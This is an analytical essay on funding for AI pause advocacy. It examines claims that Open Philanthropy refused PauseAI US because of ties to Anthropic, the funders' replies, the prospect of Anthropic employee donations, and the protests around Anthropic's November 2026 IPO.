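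Documents and press reports establish the ties beyond serious dispute. It is also safe to infer that a halt would hurt Anthropic. One reader, in a question to Karnofsky, guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would personally lose the most money from a pause. The inference is weaker for protest itself, since a few dozen people with placards outside an office have little effect on a company's value. It applies to protest only to the extent that protesters might one day get what they ask for.

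The refusal is harder to establish. Open Philanthropy published no grant to PauseAI US, but it may have rejected an application, received one and never reached a decision, or received none. Elmore described to Shapira a preliminary conversation about a cause. *The Moral Critic* dates the founding of PauseAI US to 2023 or 2024, so Open Philanthropy may have been considering an idea and its advocate before there was an organisation with a record to judge. Elmore also complained in *Holly Elmore's Shortform* about people who turned down her grant applications because "protests aren't to their tastes". She did not name the funder, and distaste for protest is a different reason from loyalty to Anthropic.

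Her word is the only evidence that the reasons were weak. When she told Shapira about the talks, she called the answers nonsensical but did not say what they were, so a listener cannot judge them. Her experience with Open Philanthropy makes her a better witness than most rejected applicants, because she knew what an ordinary conversation there was like. But she also has a grievance, and she reached her view of the motive later.

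Even if the reasons were poor, that alone doesn't show that a conflict of interest caused the refusal, because funders with no conflict probably give poor reasons quite often too. Refusals are awkward, staff have little time for them, and the real reason may be an unflattering opinion of the applicant. A reader of her post observed that the lack of a grant was consistent with anything from strong opposition to narrowly missing the bar. PauseAI US also received support through SFF, which Tallinn finances. This weakens the accusation, though critics can fairly reply that he lets other people choose the grants.

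### Lying, bias and access

Critics tend to treat three accusations as one, though each would need different evidence: that a funder lied to protect a company, that its ties biased it without its knowing, and that it wanted to stay on good terms with the industry.

Elmore's charge that Open Philanthropy lied is the most serious and the hardest to establish. Proving it would take evidence, such as internal messages, that staff knew the reasons they gave her were not their real ones. An investment by the main donor can't show that. Her other evidence, including the hearsay about "our player", suggests at most a preference for Anthropic, and people with a preference often believe the arguments that support it.

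Unconscious bias is easier to believe than deliberate wrongdoing. Critics who want donors to sell their shares mostly argue that such bias is the problem, since they expect wealth to make a pause seem less feasible to people who sincerely worry about AI. Elmore makes a similar argument about people who try to change AI companies from within, saying that the companies quickly capture them and that they then "rationalize together". This is hard to reconcile with her accusation of lying if both concern the same people, because someone who has rationalised a view believes it.

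In a reply under her own post, she gave a third explanation, writing that most of the reasons effective altruists have for dismissing a pause come down to how they think it would affect "their reputation with and access to industry". People can have this motive without owning shares in AI companies. In the shortform thread, she described the fear she sees in people's eyes at the thought of opposing AI companies or losing the legitimacy that comes from association with them. A commenter who had worked at OpenAI agreed that peer pressure, money and status affect even people who think themselves immune.

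Other observers of Open Philanthropy have given accounts that fit this third explanation better than the first. One longstanding critic thought it had become fairly relaxed about criticism of OpenAI after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, because it had no relationship left there to protect. The critic thought criticizing Anthropic was still slightly risky, especially if a grantee told the company outright to stop. If that is accurate, Open Philanthropy became more tolerant of criticism where it had already lost access, as it would if it had been protecting that access. A financial motive would also predict some of this, since Moskovitz held Anthropic shares and had no stake in OpenAI. The same critic attributed many of Open Philanthropy's other refusals to Moskovitz's politics and worry about public image.

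Another critic said he had seen Open Philanthropy block or restrain several people who wanted to explain AI risk bluntly to policymakers, on the grounds that they were too inexperienced and might do damage. He said this had become less severe over time. He attributed Open Philanthropy's emphasis on testing models and on AI companies' own safety policies to a habit of trusting those companies. He did not accuse anyone of lying, and he granted that the concern about inexperience reflected a real trade-off.

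### Objections and Elmore's answers

Several people who replied to Elmore thought she had mistaken an ordinary disagreement for corruption. One reader listed questions on which reasonable people could differ widely: whether a pause movement would work, how the public would receive it, how much useful safety work people can do inside the companies, and how likely catastrophe is. Another asked what PauseAI US had achieved and at what cost, and why, if such figures existed, they did not appear more often where sceptics could see them.

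Elmore answered that the disagreement was about more than those estimates. Her opponents, she wrote, assume that AI safety means being on good terms with the companies, and treat anything short of a full international treaty as failure for PauseAI. She thinks the strategy "works at all doses", because public support for a pause also makes weaker safety measures easier to pass. That is a reasonable account of how campaigns can succeed without winning their main demand, but it doesn't provide the requested figures, which a funder that compares grants by cost-effectiveness would want.

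In Elmore's shortform thread, a commenter quoted Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, who had said that society would gain more from a later pause, that an early one might use up the chance, and that governments had better uses for their political capital. Elmore objected that Shulman had since told her he meant pauses by one company or country acting alone, which PauseAI does not advocate. The quoted passage supports her in part, since he said he might think differently about a binding agreement among the great powers, but he also ranked an early pause well below other measures. She added that campaigners cannot time public opinion, so anyone who wants a pause at any date has to begin asking now. Her point about campaigning and his argument about when governments should act can both be true, because a group could build support now for a pause that begins later.

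Elmore's best-known retort is that effective altruists would not come to the protests, then cited the small turnout as grounds for dismissing a pause. The complaint is fair, because people who stay away can't treat their own absence as independent evidence. But PauseAI US describes itself as a coalition of all kinds of people, and Elmore told Shapira that 60 to 80 per cent of the public supports its positions, depending on the question. If so, effective altruists are a tiny part of the possible crowd, and their absence explains only some of the small turnout. She maintains that even small protests made news, although PauseAI US now concentrates on connecting constituents with their elected representatives.

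Elmore's tone drew as many objections as her arguments. One reader found it sad that she didn't seem open to persuasion while complaining that others weren't, and she replied, "You're right, I'm not." She accused another of threatening not to care about AI risk because she had made him uncomfortable. A third person then pointed out that he had worked with a member of her team on a project supporting grassroots outreach to Congress. But one commenter thought her bluntness attracted people who were tired of effective altruism's manners and still cared about AI risk. Elmore said she did not want supporters who joined because she had been nice to them.

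This might bear on whether a cautious funder would have backed Elmore anyway, but not on whether Open Philanthropy misled her. A more substantial episode came in early 2024, when Elmore wrote in publicity for a protest at OpenAI that the company had changed its charter, the document that sets out its guiding principles. It had changed only its usage policy. She told protesters about the mistake, corrected the materials she could find and went ahead with the protest. Mikhail Samin, who attended, thought this inadequate and wanted the effective altruism community to have a way to restrain such actions. Elmore refused, saying that PauseAI US was not an effective altruist organisation and did not need the movement's approval.

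A funder worried about message discipline could cite that error in good faith, though Elmore could reply that it was corrected. The error came after the 2023 talks, so it can't explain what Open Philanthropy told her during them.

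## The funders' replies and the reasons that involve no company

Open Philanthropy's staff and donors have replied to their critics several times since 2023, usually about their grants in general or a different applicant. They didn't mention Elmore's talks in any of these replies. They gave several reasons for avoiding protest that don't depend on anyone's ties to Anthropic or OpenAI, and some of those reasons are good.

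### Muehlhauser's statement

Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's senior programme officer for AI governance and policy, gave the fullest reply. He wrote in late 2024 that he kept encountering misconceptions about what his colleagues funded and why. He said Open Philanthropy turned down the vast majority of the opportunities it came across, and most outside guesses he had seen about particular refusals were wrong. Very often, he said, the staff thought a project was good but believed someone else should fund it, or had other priorities that quarter.

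Muehlhauser also rejected the idea that Open Philanthropy shielded AI companies. He thought the leading companies were creating enormous risks and taking inadequate precautions, and that people should criticise specific reckless behaviour. Several grantees regularly did so in their official communications, but he thought such criticism was too rare. He added that groups Open Philanthropy had directed money to often advocated policies that nearly all the leading companies seemed to oppose. When some readers doubted him, he posted a colleague's list of examples of staff and grantees criticising the companies. A reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy did not appear to fund two of the journalists on the list, and Muehlhauser corrected the list.

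This is good evidence against the cruder accusations, because a funder that wanted its grantees to keep quiet would be unlikely to tell them in public to speak up more. But a group can criticise a company's conduct and still be on good terms with it, whereas PauseAI US wants the company to stop its main work. The examples would be a better test of Elmore's complaint if someone sorted them by company and counted how many of the critics had asked Anthropic to halt.

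Muehlhauser also had a tie to Anthropic. He was one of its four directors in October 2023, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published by Politico that month. Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine told Politico that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. But a director still has a duty to the company, and a campaign to halt AI development would have fallen within Muehlhauser's field at Open Philanthropy. There is no evidence that he handled Elmore's approach or knew about it. But she made it in 2023, and of the funder's personal ties to Anthropic that year, his was among the closest to the decision she complains about. Open Philanthropy could help its case by saying whether he took part.

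His point about other donors comes closest to explaining why a protest group might get nothing. He wrote that some organisations may prefer money from funders without Open Philanthropy's past or present connections to AI companies. That is sensible, since a group that pickets Anthropic would look odd if an Anthropic investor funded it. But he also concedes part of the critics' case. If those connections make Open Philanthropy the wrong funder for protest, they help explain why it did not fund protest, even if nobody there wanted to protect Anthropic. But the preference he described is the applicant's, and Elmore had gone to Open Philanthropy herself.

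The argument also depends on there being other donors. Muehlhauser said that in the previous year Open Philanthropy had helped move tens of millions of dollars from donors other than Good Ventures to work on catastrophic risks. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, replied that Good Ventures still accounted for about 95 per cent of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, particularly for his own team. Habryka offered to bet that the figure was above 90 per cent for the whole organisation but conceded that it could be substantially lower in AI governance. The exchange did not settle how much of the other donors' money a protest group could realistically hope for.

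Muehlhauser said that Open Philanthropy was very uncertain about how large the risk from AI was, which dangers mattered most and what would reduce them. It had therefore spent most of its AI money on training people and producing basic knowledge, and less on campaigns for specific measures. On that reasoning, a funder would hesitate to back a campaign for a pause even if its donor had no connection to Anthropic. But he also said that grantees advocated many different policies, some of them nearly opposite to one another, so Open Philanthropy could have spent a little on the case for a pause too.

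### Two narrower denials

The best-supported denial concerns AI Safety Camp, a training programme whose leaders had taken part in Stop AI protests. A critic argued that funding it would be political suicide for Open Philanthropy because of one leader's public stances. The head of the team that funds training and recruitment, who had assessed the programme, replied that the protests played no part in the rejection. The decision came before the post the critic had cited as evidence. The critic thanked the grantmaker and promised to change the text.

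This is much better evidence than a general statement, because it comes from someone who worked on the decision and includes a date that others could check. But it applies only to training programmes. The grantmaker thought it "quite unlikely" that a leader's involvement in protests, on its own, would matter much in a decision about one. Funding a programme that teaches research and has protesters among its leaders is very different from funding an organisation whose main work is protest.

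Levine made a broader denial when Politico asked about the Horizon fellowship, calling it misguided to suggest that the organisation, its funders or its grantees "are motivated by pecuniary interests". Moskovitz told Politico that he had invested in Anthropic for the same reason he made grants, to make advanced AI safer, and that any returns would go back into philanthropy.

Critics quoted in Politico suspected that the fellows would steer Congress towards licences for AI developers, which Anthropic and OpenAI could easily obtain but smaller rivals could not. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought licensing would entrench the existing leaders. Levine answered that rules for the most powerful models would impose special costs on rich companies and help everyone else. His view has some support, because people in Open Philanthropy's network and an Anthropic founder disagreed about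 licensing. Researchers at RAND, a think tank that Open Philanthropy funded, were promoting licences in 2023, while Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, publicly opposed them that June because they looked like "picking winners".

Levine's denial covered only money, though, not friendship or access. And a spokesman can't really vouch for the motives of every donor and grantee.

### Karnofsky's case against a partial pause

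Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, explained his position in *We're Not Ready* in October 2023. He said he was writing for himself rather than his employer, and he declared his conflict of interest at the top.

His view of the danger was close to the protesters'. He put the chance of a world run by AI systems with goals of their own at between 10 and 90 per cent if developers built such systems soon and on the current path. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, governments would enforce a worldwide pause on making general AI systems more capable, on building more of the specialised hardware for training them, and on research into more efficient training. The pause might last for decades, perhaps with small steps forward whenever scientists could show that the risk was negligible.

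But he feared that a campaign for this would win only a "partial pause". Some countries might stop while others carried on. Or a government might ban very large training runs but let companies stockpile chips and refine their methods, so that progress came in a rush once the ban ended. If a law were badly enforced, mainly the people most worried about the risks would obey it, and those least worried would take the lead. If nothing terrible happened during the pause, the public might also decide that its advocates had raised a false alarm.

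Karnofsky thought a moratorium passed by the US Congress on training anything larger than the current best models would probably be good, provided it had broad public support, even if other countries had not yet joined. He thought it would be bad to impose a pause through an executive order that had patchy enforcement, did not affect hardware and would probably be cancelled by the next president. He had little confidence in either judgement.

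He preferred responsible scaling policies, in which a company specifies in advance which dangerous abilities would make it stop until it had adequate protections. He argued that people who thought the risks were distant or modest could accept these policies too, so the policies could create much wider agreement that companies should stop under some conditions. He added that such policies were not enough, and that regulation should almost certainly end up stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves.

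One reader found the first half of the post close to his own views and wondered how much Karnofsky's conflicts of interest had to do with the second half. The question is fair, because scaling policies suited Anthropic, which already had one, far better than an immediate halt would have. But the merits of the argument about partial pauses don't depend on Karnofsky. Many people with no stake in any AI company could worry about a law that stops only the careful developers.

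The argument is a reason to be choosy about pauses, but it does much less to justify refusing to fund pause advocacy. The moratorium Karnofsky would have welcomed needed broad public support, which pause advocates were trying to build. He seems to have seen this himself. He wrote in a footnote that although he was unsure whether he should campaign for a particular policy, "at least someone should be trying it", partly to learn how far anyone could mobilise the public. He also worried that people would mistake his silence for opposition. So Open Philanthropy's co-founder thought someone should try this in the same year that, according to Elmore, the organisation would not even explore the idea. His colleagues may not have agreed with him, or may not have thought PauseAI US was the right group to try it.

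Karnofsky has also objected to people deducing his opinions from his marriage. Some had reasoned that he must agree with Anthropic on a particular issue, or approve of a particular person's taking a job there, because his wife was its president. He said this reasoning was unreliable and had been wrong in more than one case. He is surely right, since spouses often disagree about their employers. But when readers took him to be dismissing the conflict of interest, he apologised and said he had not meant to say "it isn't affecting my views", so he was not claiming to be unaffected. His objection also doesn't address the critics' main worry. They can suspect that he would dislike paying people to picket his wife's company without knowing his opinion on any one issue.

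### Doubts about protest and about the protesters

A grantmaker might turn down a protest group after concluding that protest does not work, or that it works but would achieve the wrong thing. One writer on the effective altruism movement's main forum argued for the second view. Some moratoriums on technology end quickly, like the one scientists placed on recombinant DNA research in 1974, while others become permanent bans. The writer thought effective altruists who pushed for a generic pause would make an indefinite one more likely, and that an indefinite pause would probably do more harm than good.

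The readers of Karnofsky's post argued about the first. One thought that campaigners did not need legislation, because a grassroots moral backlash could stigmatise AI researchers and their funders until the industry shut down. Another agreed that a vocal minority could be enough, citing the opponents of genetically modified crops and of vaccines, and expected AI to end up like nuclear power. A sceptic replied that the leading AI companies were already too powerful. The first reader called them "very small potatoes", with a few thousand staff and a few tens of billions of dollars. That comparison no longer holds, since Anthropic alone was worth more than $1 trillion when it listed. Another reader doubted that voters would support a long pause that included hardware, because it would effectively dismantle Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, and put many people out of work.

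In a later post, again speaking for himself, Muehlhauser wrote that a lack of political will was the greatest barrier to reducing the risk, and that people who believed superintelligent AI would kill everyone should say so "loudly and repeatedly". But he credited most concrete progress, such as export controls on chips and the network of government institutes that test AI models, to dozens of people who had worked behind the scenes for years. He thought public argument might be necessary but was a small part of the work.

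This is about as close as an Open Philanthropy grantmaker has come to explaining why he would rank public campaigning low without thinking it worthless. It is a plausible reading of what had happened by then. But officials rarely act behind the scenes on something the public does not care about, and Muehlhauser himself named political will as the scarcest resource. If that is right, an additional dollar spent on campaigning might achieve more because others have neglected it, even if campaigning contributed little to past successes. A funder could weigh these points and decide either way.

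Doubts about a particular group are even easier to explain. One commenter said that an outsider could hardly judge an advocacy organisation. He would want to know whether it was offending the people it needed, whether its proposals were realistic, and whether it took attention away from better groups. He lacked that information, so he relied on the fact that well-informed funders had looked at a seemingly strong case and declined it. Many donors probably think like this, so one refusal from Open Philanthropy can discourage others, which makes it more important that the original reasons were sound.

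### Grantmakers who came from research

The commenter was responding to the former executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), who had written a long series of posts about why advocacy lacked money. CAIP was a Washington organisation that lobbied Congress for ambitious AI laws, and it closed in 2025 after Open Philanthropy decided not to fund it. The director blamed some of CAIP's own hiring mistakes, but also funders who set the bar for advocacy too high. He thought they did so mainly because of who they were.

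To test this, he went through the public biographies of AI safety grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF. He counted someone as an expert in political advocacy only if they had worked in politics or government for several years and had been directly engaged in persuading others to adopt a position. He found one clear expert, five possible ones and ten people with slight experience, against fifteen whose background was mainly in research. He counted each possible expert as half an expert and each person with slight experience as 15 per cent of one, and added part of both groups to the researchers. That gave him the equivalent of 19 researchers and 5 advocates, or nearly four to one. He estimated that the funders' grants favoured research over advocacy by about three to one.

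He chose the weights himself, after CAIP had lost its funding. He also counted recent graduates as researchers, which raises the ratio. But the gap is so large that reasonable changes to the weights would not close it. He sent drafts to all five funders and corrected the factual errors they found, and he says none of them answered the central point.

A shortage of campaigners among grantmakers could easily produce a bias against protest. People tend to see the value in work like their own, and a former researcher may find it hard to tell a good rally from a bad one. Open Philanthropy warned in 2016 that its way of working could leave decisions to an intellectually insulated group whose members reinforced one another's views. Still, the comparison doesn't prove that grantmakers' backgrounds drove the grants, because funders who believed in research from the start would both hire researchers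 and fund research. The director's remedy also might not help a group like PauseAI US. He wanted funders to hire people with long experience on Capitol Hill, and some of them would probably think meetings more useful than picketing.

Open Philanthropy turned down even CAIP, which lobbied legislators in the conventional way, so the funder's refusals evidently did not depend on a dislike of protest. This fits a general preference for research over advocacy, but it does not rule out a concern for Anthropic, since the laws CAIP wanted might have been costly for the company too.

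The director also complained that the funders had no written criteria for judging advocacy. At the agency where he used to help counties award grants for homelessness services, applicants saw in advance how many points they could earn for each result. At CAIP, he never learned how many meetings with officials, or how much press coverage, Open Philanthropy expected for $2 million. Written criteria are harder to devise for AI policy, where nobody can observe whether a grant prevented a catastrophe. But without them, even an honest funder will struggle to show that it turned a group down on its merits, and an applicant who suspects a hidden motive has no standard to check the decision against.

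### Good Ventures and its reputation

In 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave a few areas that made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grants, and would not take on new causes in the near future. Alexander Berger apologised to the grantees who lost funding and warned that Open Philanthropy would now set a higher bar for any grant that took up Good Ventures' limited time and attention. Nobody published a full list of the areas. Berger mentioned that research on whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration would go unfunded, and commenters who knew the field said the same of work on the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as shrimp.

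None of these subjects had much to do with Anthropic's profits. They were unusual and easy to mock, and defending them took effort from Moskovitz. Under the announcement, he discussed the decision in comments that no longer show his name because he has deleted his account. He objected to people who reduced the decision to "PR risk". He wrote that his energy, attention, capacity for stress and political influence ran out sooner than money. He wanted to devote more of them to AI safety and less to subjects he was less sure about.

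One of Moskovitz's examples is especially relevant to protest. In 2019, his foundation made a grant to a group that later, in unrelated work, supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. Moskovitz said that he had not even voted for Boudin, that people in the city still reviled him over the connection, and that a public clarification helped only a little. He had once suggested endowing an independent body to make the more unusual grants. His team told him it was naive to expect critics to accept that the choices were out of his hands, and he came to agree.

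Someone with that experience would be wary of protest groups whatever his investments. A protest group can surprise its donor in an afternoon, which research institutes seldom do, as PauseAI found after the attack on Altman's home. Delegating the choice, as Tallinn does, would not have reassured Moskovitz either.

In the podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), Habryka said that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation sometime between mid-2023 and early 2024. After that, he said, Open Philanthropy's staff could recommend only projects whose reputational risk was obviously low, because they had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Open Philanthropy declined to record a reply but sent a written response, which the hosts read out. Elsewhere, Habryka claimed that the withdrawal had also cut off funding to organisations associated with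 the abandoned subjects, even for their other work.

Habryka has reason to be harsh, because Open Philanthropy had cut much of Lightcone's funding. In the comments on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a reader who defended Moskovitz thought the account left too much out. The reader had the impression that Moskovitz also felt morally responsible for what his money did and found it draining to answer for projects he had no time to examine. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had complained about particular misreadings but had confirmed the broad picture. In 2024, Moskovitz accepted Habryka's report that his decisions had made Open Philanthropy's staff more cautious, but said this wasn't his aim and that he would try to limit it. If staff had become that cautious, a protest group could lose its chance of a grant without Moskovitz ever hearing of it.

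On this account, the ties to Anthropic were only a minor cause of the funders' reluctance. Habryka attributed Good Ventures' reluctance to fund right-of-centre policy groups to Moskovitz's involvement with the Democratic Party, and said explicitly that conflicts of interest were not the reason. He also thinks Open Philanthropy would probably be doing good if Karnofsky still ran it, and another reader who went through about four years of its grants preferred those from Karnofsky's time. Karnofsky was the leader with the closest family tie to Anthropic, so if that tie had been the main cause of caution, one would expect critics to have been unhappier while he was in charge. These opinions are only weak evidence, because neither person was judging grants for protest, and Moskovitz owned his Anthropic shares throughout.

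The dates are a bigger problem for the reputational explanation. Elmore's talks took place in 2023, before Good Ventures announced its withdrawal and possibly before Moskovitz's attitude changed. Habryka says that Good Ventures had until then approved almost everything Open Philanthropy recommended, and that staff told him as late as 2023 that the organisation would very rarely reject a grant most of them thought clearly better than average. Muehlhauser disputes this, saying that staff often disagreed and never decided by majority vote. If Habryka is roughly right, though, the staff who talked to Elmore were probably giving their own judgement, and worry about Moskovitz's reputation explains the later silence towards PauseAI US better than it explains the first refusal.

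In October 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures would again consider research on the moral status of AI systems, along with a wider range of right-of-centre policy work, case by case. The update did not mention protest.

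## Influence through friends, careers and Anthropic staff donations

Holly Elmore believes that Open Philanthropy turned her down to serve Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's staff deny shielding AI companies. Other critics think potential funders of protest found other projects more appealing because they had friends at Anthropic, hoped to work there, or expected its staff to become donors. On this milder view, nobody lied or decided to withhold money from protest.

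### A trap that nobody designed

A writer on effective altruism's main forum set out this view in the spring of 2026, after reading Transformer's article on Anthropic staff and their giving. The writer borrowed the term Moloch from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who used it for competitive traps in which everyone acts sensibly and the result suits nobody. The writer admitted the label fits loosely, since effective altruists mostly cooperate with one another. Regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer the people meant to police it, is a closer comparison.

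According to this argument, some effective altruists took jobs at AI companies because they had decided that AI was among the most important causes. A few of those companies became enormously valuable and made their staff rich. Those staff now want to give money away, and they tend to use advisers and charities that their own movement built, including charities that evaluate Anthropic. Without anyone having to arrange it, groups whose work is compatible with Anthropic staying in business can therefore expect more of this money than PauseAI and others that want the company to slow down or stop, which can expect little.

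The writer thought the process would be hard to notice from the inside. People who join Anthropic because they worry about AI gradually adopt its idea of what safety work is, and since their friends and the charities they support share that idea, the change feels like learning. They also can't easily check the idea against results, because nobody can count averted AI catastrophes the way a malaria net charity can count the deaths it prevents. Donors therefore rely on the opinions of experts, many of whom work at the companies or with them.

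A reader added, and the writer agreed, that selection begins at hiring, because Anthropic was partly built by people who already believed in its approach. Like the early investors, employees may therefore have had doubts about protest before they owned shares.

Conference registrations reported by Transformer give some idea of how close Anthropic and the effective altruism community are. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

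The writer defines capture more strictly than ordinary bias. A charity is captured once its dependence on a donor has damaged its ability to publish findings that would hurt the donor, even if it has no such findings. A drug company that pays the institute testing its drugs creates this problem even if the drugs work and the researchers are honest. The definition fits evaluators better than protesters, because a protest group that gets nothing from Anthropic's staff can still attack the company, though with less money.

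Thousands of employees will not all think alike, and some may well fund pause advocacy, but the writer replied that the argument requires only enough agreement to shift total giving. Staff have donated in support of regulation. By March 2026 they had given $401,250 to campaigns supporting four politicians whom people in the field regard as champions of AI safety, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener. Anthropic itself gave $40 million during the year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. But regulation threatens a company much less than a halt would, so these gifts don't show that staff would fund protest.

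The writer also named factors that might prevent the problem. Governments are spending more on AI safety, and foundations outside effective altruism, such as Hewlett and MacArthur, have begun to fund it. Grantmakers may also have safeguards that outsiders don't know about. The writer did not know what rules Coefficient Giving had and asked readers to explain them.

Three predictions followed, all for the next five years:

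- Money from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40 per cent of the funding for AI safety non-profits.
- Groups that have recommended binding limits on the most advanced AI will grow more slowly than the field as a whole.
- METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, will grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it finds substantial money from governments or elsewhere outside the industry.

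The writer promised to concede if more than half of the money came from outside the industry and the groups' findings led to binding limits on Anthropic.

The second prediction, the one about protest, could come true for innocent reasons. Donors who sincerely thought that campaigns for binding limits were a poor use of money would also let the groups running them grow slowly. The third is weak because METR already refuses much of the money in question, so slow growth might only be a result of that refusal.

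The prospect of donations from Anthropic's employees can only help to explain decisions from about late 2025 onwards. According to Transformer, the employees first had a chance to sell shares in February 2026, and hardly anyone can have been counting on their donations in 2023, when Elmore had her talks with Open Philanthropy. Friendships and career hopes could already have mattered then.

### How much money is coming

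All seven Anthropic co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Estimates of the pledge's value tripled within a year, mostly because the share price rose. Transformer relied on Forbes's guess that each founder owned about 1.8 per cent of Anthropic. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used the last private share price before the company went public. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report published by KSL, used the public offering price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) followed the shares through their first three days of trading.

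| Date | Basis | Value of the founders' pledge | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $380 billion company valuation | $37.8 billion | Transformer |
| October 2026 | Founders' holdings of about $99 billion | Nearly $80 billion | Sataua |
| 18 November 2026 | Offer price of $83 a share | $112 billion | KSL |
| 23 November 2026 | Closing price of $87.64 | About $118 billion | Calculated from Canelakes |

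News reports also disagree about the company's total value. Canelakes gives $1.5 trillion at the offer price. For the end of the first day, The Standard (2026) gives $1.3 trillion, while Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, gives about $1.76 trillion. The two first-day figures probably differ because the larger matches a count that includes options and stock awards not yet turned into shares, while the smaller seems to leave them out. Nolan adds that the value later slipped closer to $1 trillion. Some of that apparent fall may also come from a change of method, since on 23 November the shares were only about 10 per cent below their first close.

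The founders' money is the least certain part of the windfall. Anthropic's prospectus calls their pledges to give "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when, how much, or to whom they will give. They may also have to wait up to a year to sell most of their shares.

Employees' donations are closer to arriving. About half of the staff take part in a programme that matches the shares they pledge to charity, at three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. Canelakes cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would draw roughly $53 billion in matching shares at $95 each. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some of the money will then sit in donor-advised funds, which let donors take the tax deduction immediately and choose the charities later, with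 no deadline for paying out.

Anthropic has also put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns outright. It has not said when the fund will start giving. Unlike donations from employees, who can choose their own charities, a grant from this fund to a group picketing Anthropic would come from the company itself.

These sums suggest the forum writer's first prediction could easily come true. The funder bulletin's forecasts imply that AI safety will receive about $1.8 billion in 2026. If other donors kept giving at that rate, money from Anthropic shares would pass 40 per cent of the total once it reached $1.2 billion a year. That is less than 2 per cent of what employees have pledged, including the company's match, so the prediction could hold even though much of the rest will go to global health, animal welfare and other causes.

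Such a large sum could affect behaviour before anyone spends it. The director of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals, told the Associated Press that he had met a couple of Anthropic employees and was getting to know the advisers who help donors plan their giving. He said his organisation had tried to be "gentle and slow and respectful". This is normal in fundraising, and his charity has no quarrel with Anthropic. A group that wants to picket the company can't easily approach its staff this way, and a charity hoping for donations from those staff has a reason to avoid appearing beside the picketers.

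The organisations that advise Anthropic employees on their donations may have more influence over funding for protest than the employees themselves. Transformer predicted that Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and a few similar organisations would receive or direct much of the money, because newly rich people with demanding jobs have little time to study charities. If so, these organisations' existing views on protest, whether justified or not, will affect how far more money is spent. Alexander Berger said in July 2026 that Coefficient Giving might grow a lot, though he did not expect it to become overwhelmingly dominant.

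### Which groups will take it

The organisations likely to receive these donations have different rules about accepting them. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. That rule might allow a gift from an ordinary engineer, but METR said it had generally been stricter in practice and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality and the appearance of it. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, takes no money from companies that develop the most advanced AI or, at present, from their employees.

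Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, the research group FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organisations and a supporter of a halt, have published no rule about gifts from the companies' employees. They may still refuse some gifts, but outsiders can't predict which, and donors can't check a refusal against a published rule. Donor-advised funds make rules about employee gifts harder to apply, because money can pass through them without the donor's name.

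The February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy recommends that independent bodies review companies' safety claims, and requires those bodies to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on it, has noted that many Anthropic employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become a major source of donations for such reviewers. The budget of a charity that depended on those donations would rise and fall with Anthropic's share price, even though the charity owned no shares.

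METR's rule protects it from that, but few groups could afford to copy that rule if staff donations became the field's main source of money. A group that pickets Anthropic would lose less money by adopting the rule, since it can expect few such donations anyway.

Jacob Coxon worked at OpenAI for three years and at Anthropic for a few months, then resigned in September 2026, accusing both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. He left before his Anthropic shares had fully vested but kept his stake in OpenAI, which he called "blood money". After people mocked him for wanting to keep it, he promised its full value to AI safety organisations, without naming any. If some of it went to PauseAI US or a similar group, money from an AI company's shares would fund a campaign against AI companies.

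### The protests of 19 November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and two groups protested outside its San Francisco headquarters that day. Stop AI had been there two days earlier, according to KALW's *Protestors gathered in San Francisco ahead of Anthropic's IPO this week* (2026). The group's members sang that the AI race was marching on and they must not comply.

Ban RSI organized the first rally on the 19th. The group campaigns against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. Its main demand was that governments ban the practice or companies give it up voluntarily, according to Raemon's LessWrong post *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)* (2026). UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*, citing The Guardian, reported that about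 three dozen people from the two groups had arrived by the scheduled 11 a.m. start. Later estimates were higher. Digital Journal's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026) put the crowd at around a hundred, and Nolan put it at more than 100.

Coxon, the most prominent speaker, said that it didn't matter whether people invested in Anthropic and that the company should lobby governments and work with its rivals to bring about a complete ban, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety and now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, asked people to imagine a swarm of AIs running experiments, sharing the results and training new AIs, with the companies planning to automate the whole process. Sydney von Arx, speaking for Ban RSI, called for a worldwide ban. The AI educator Rob Miles also joined them.

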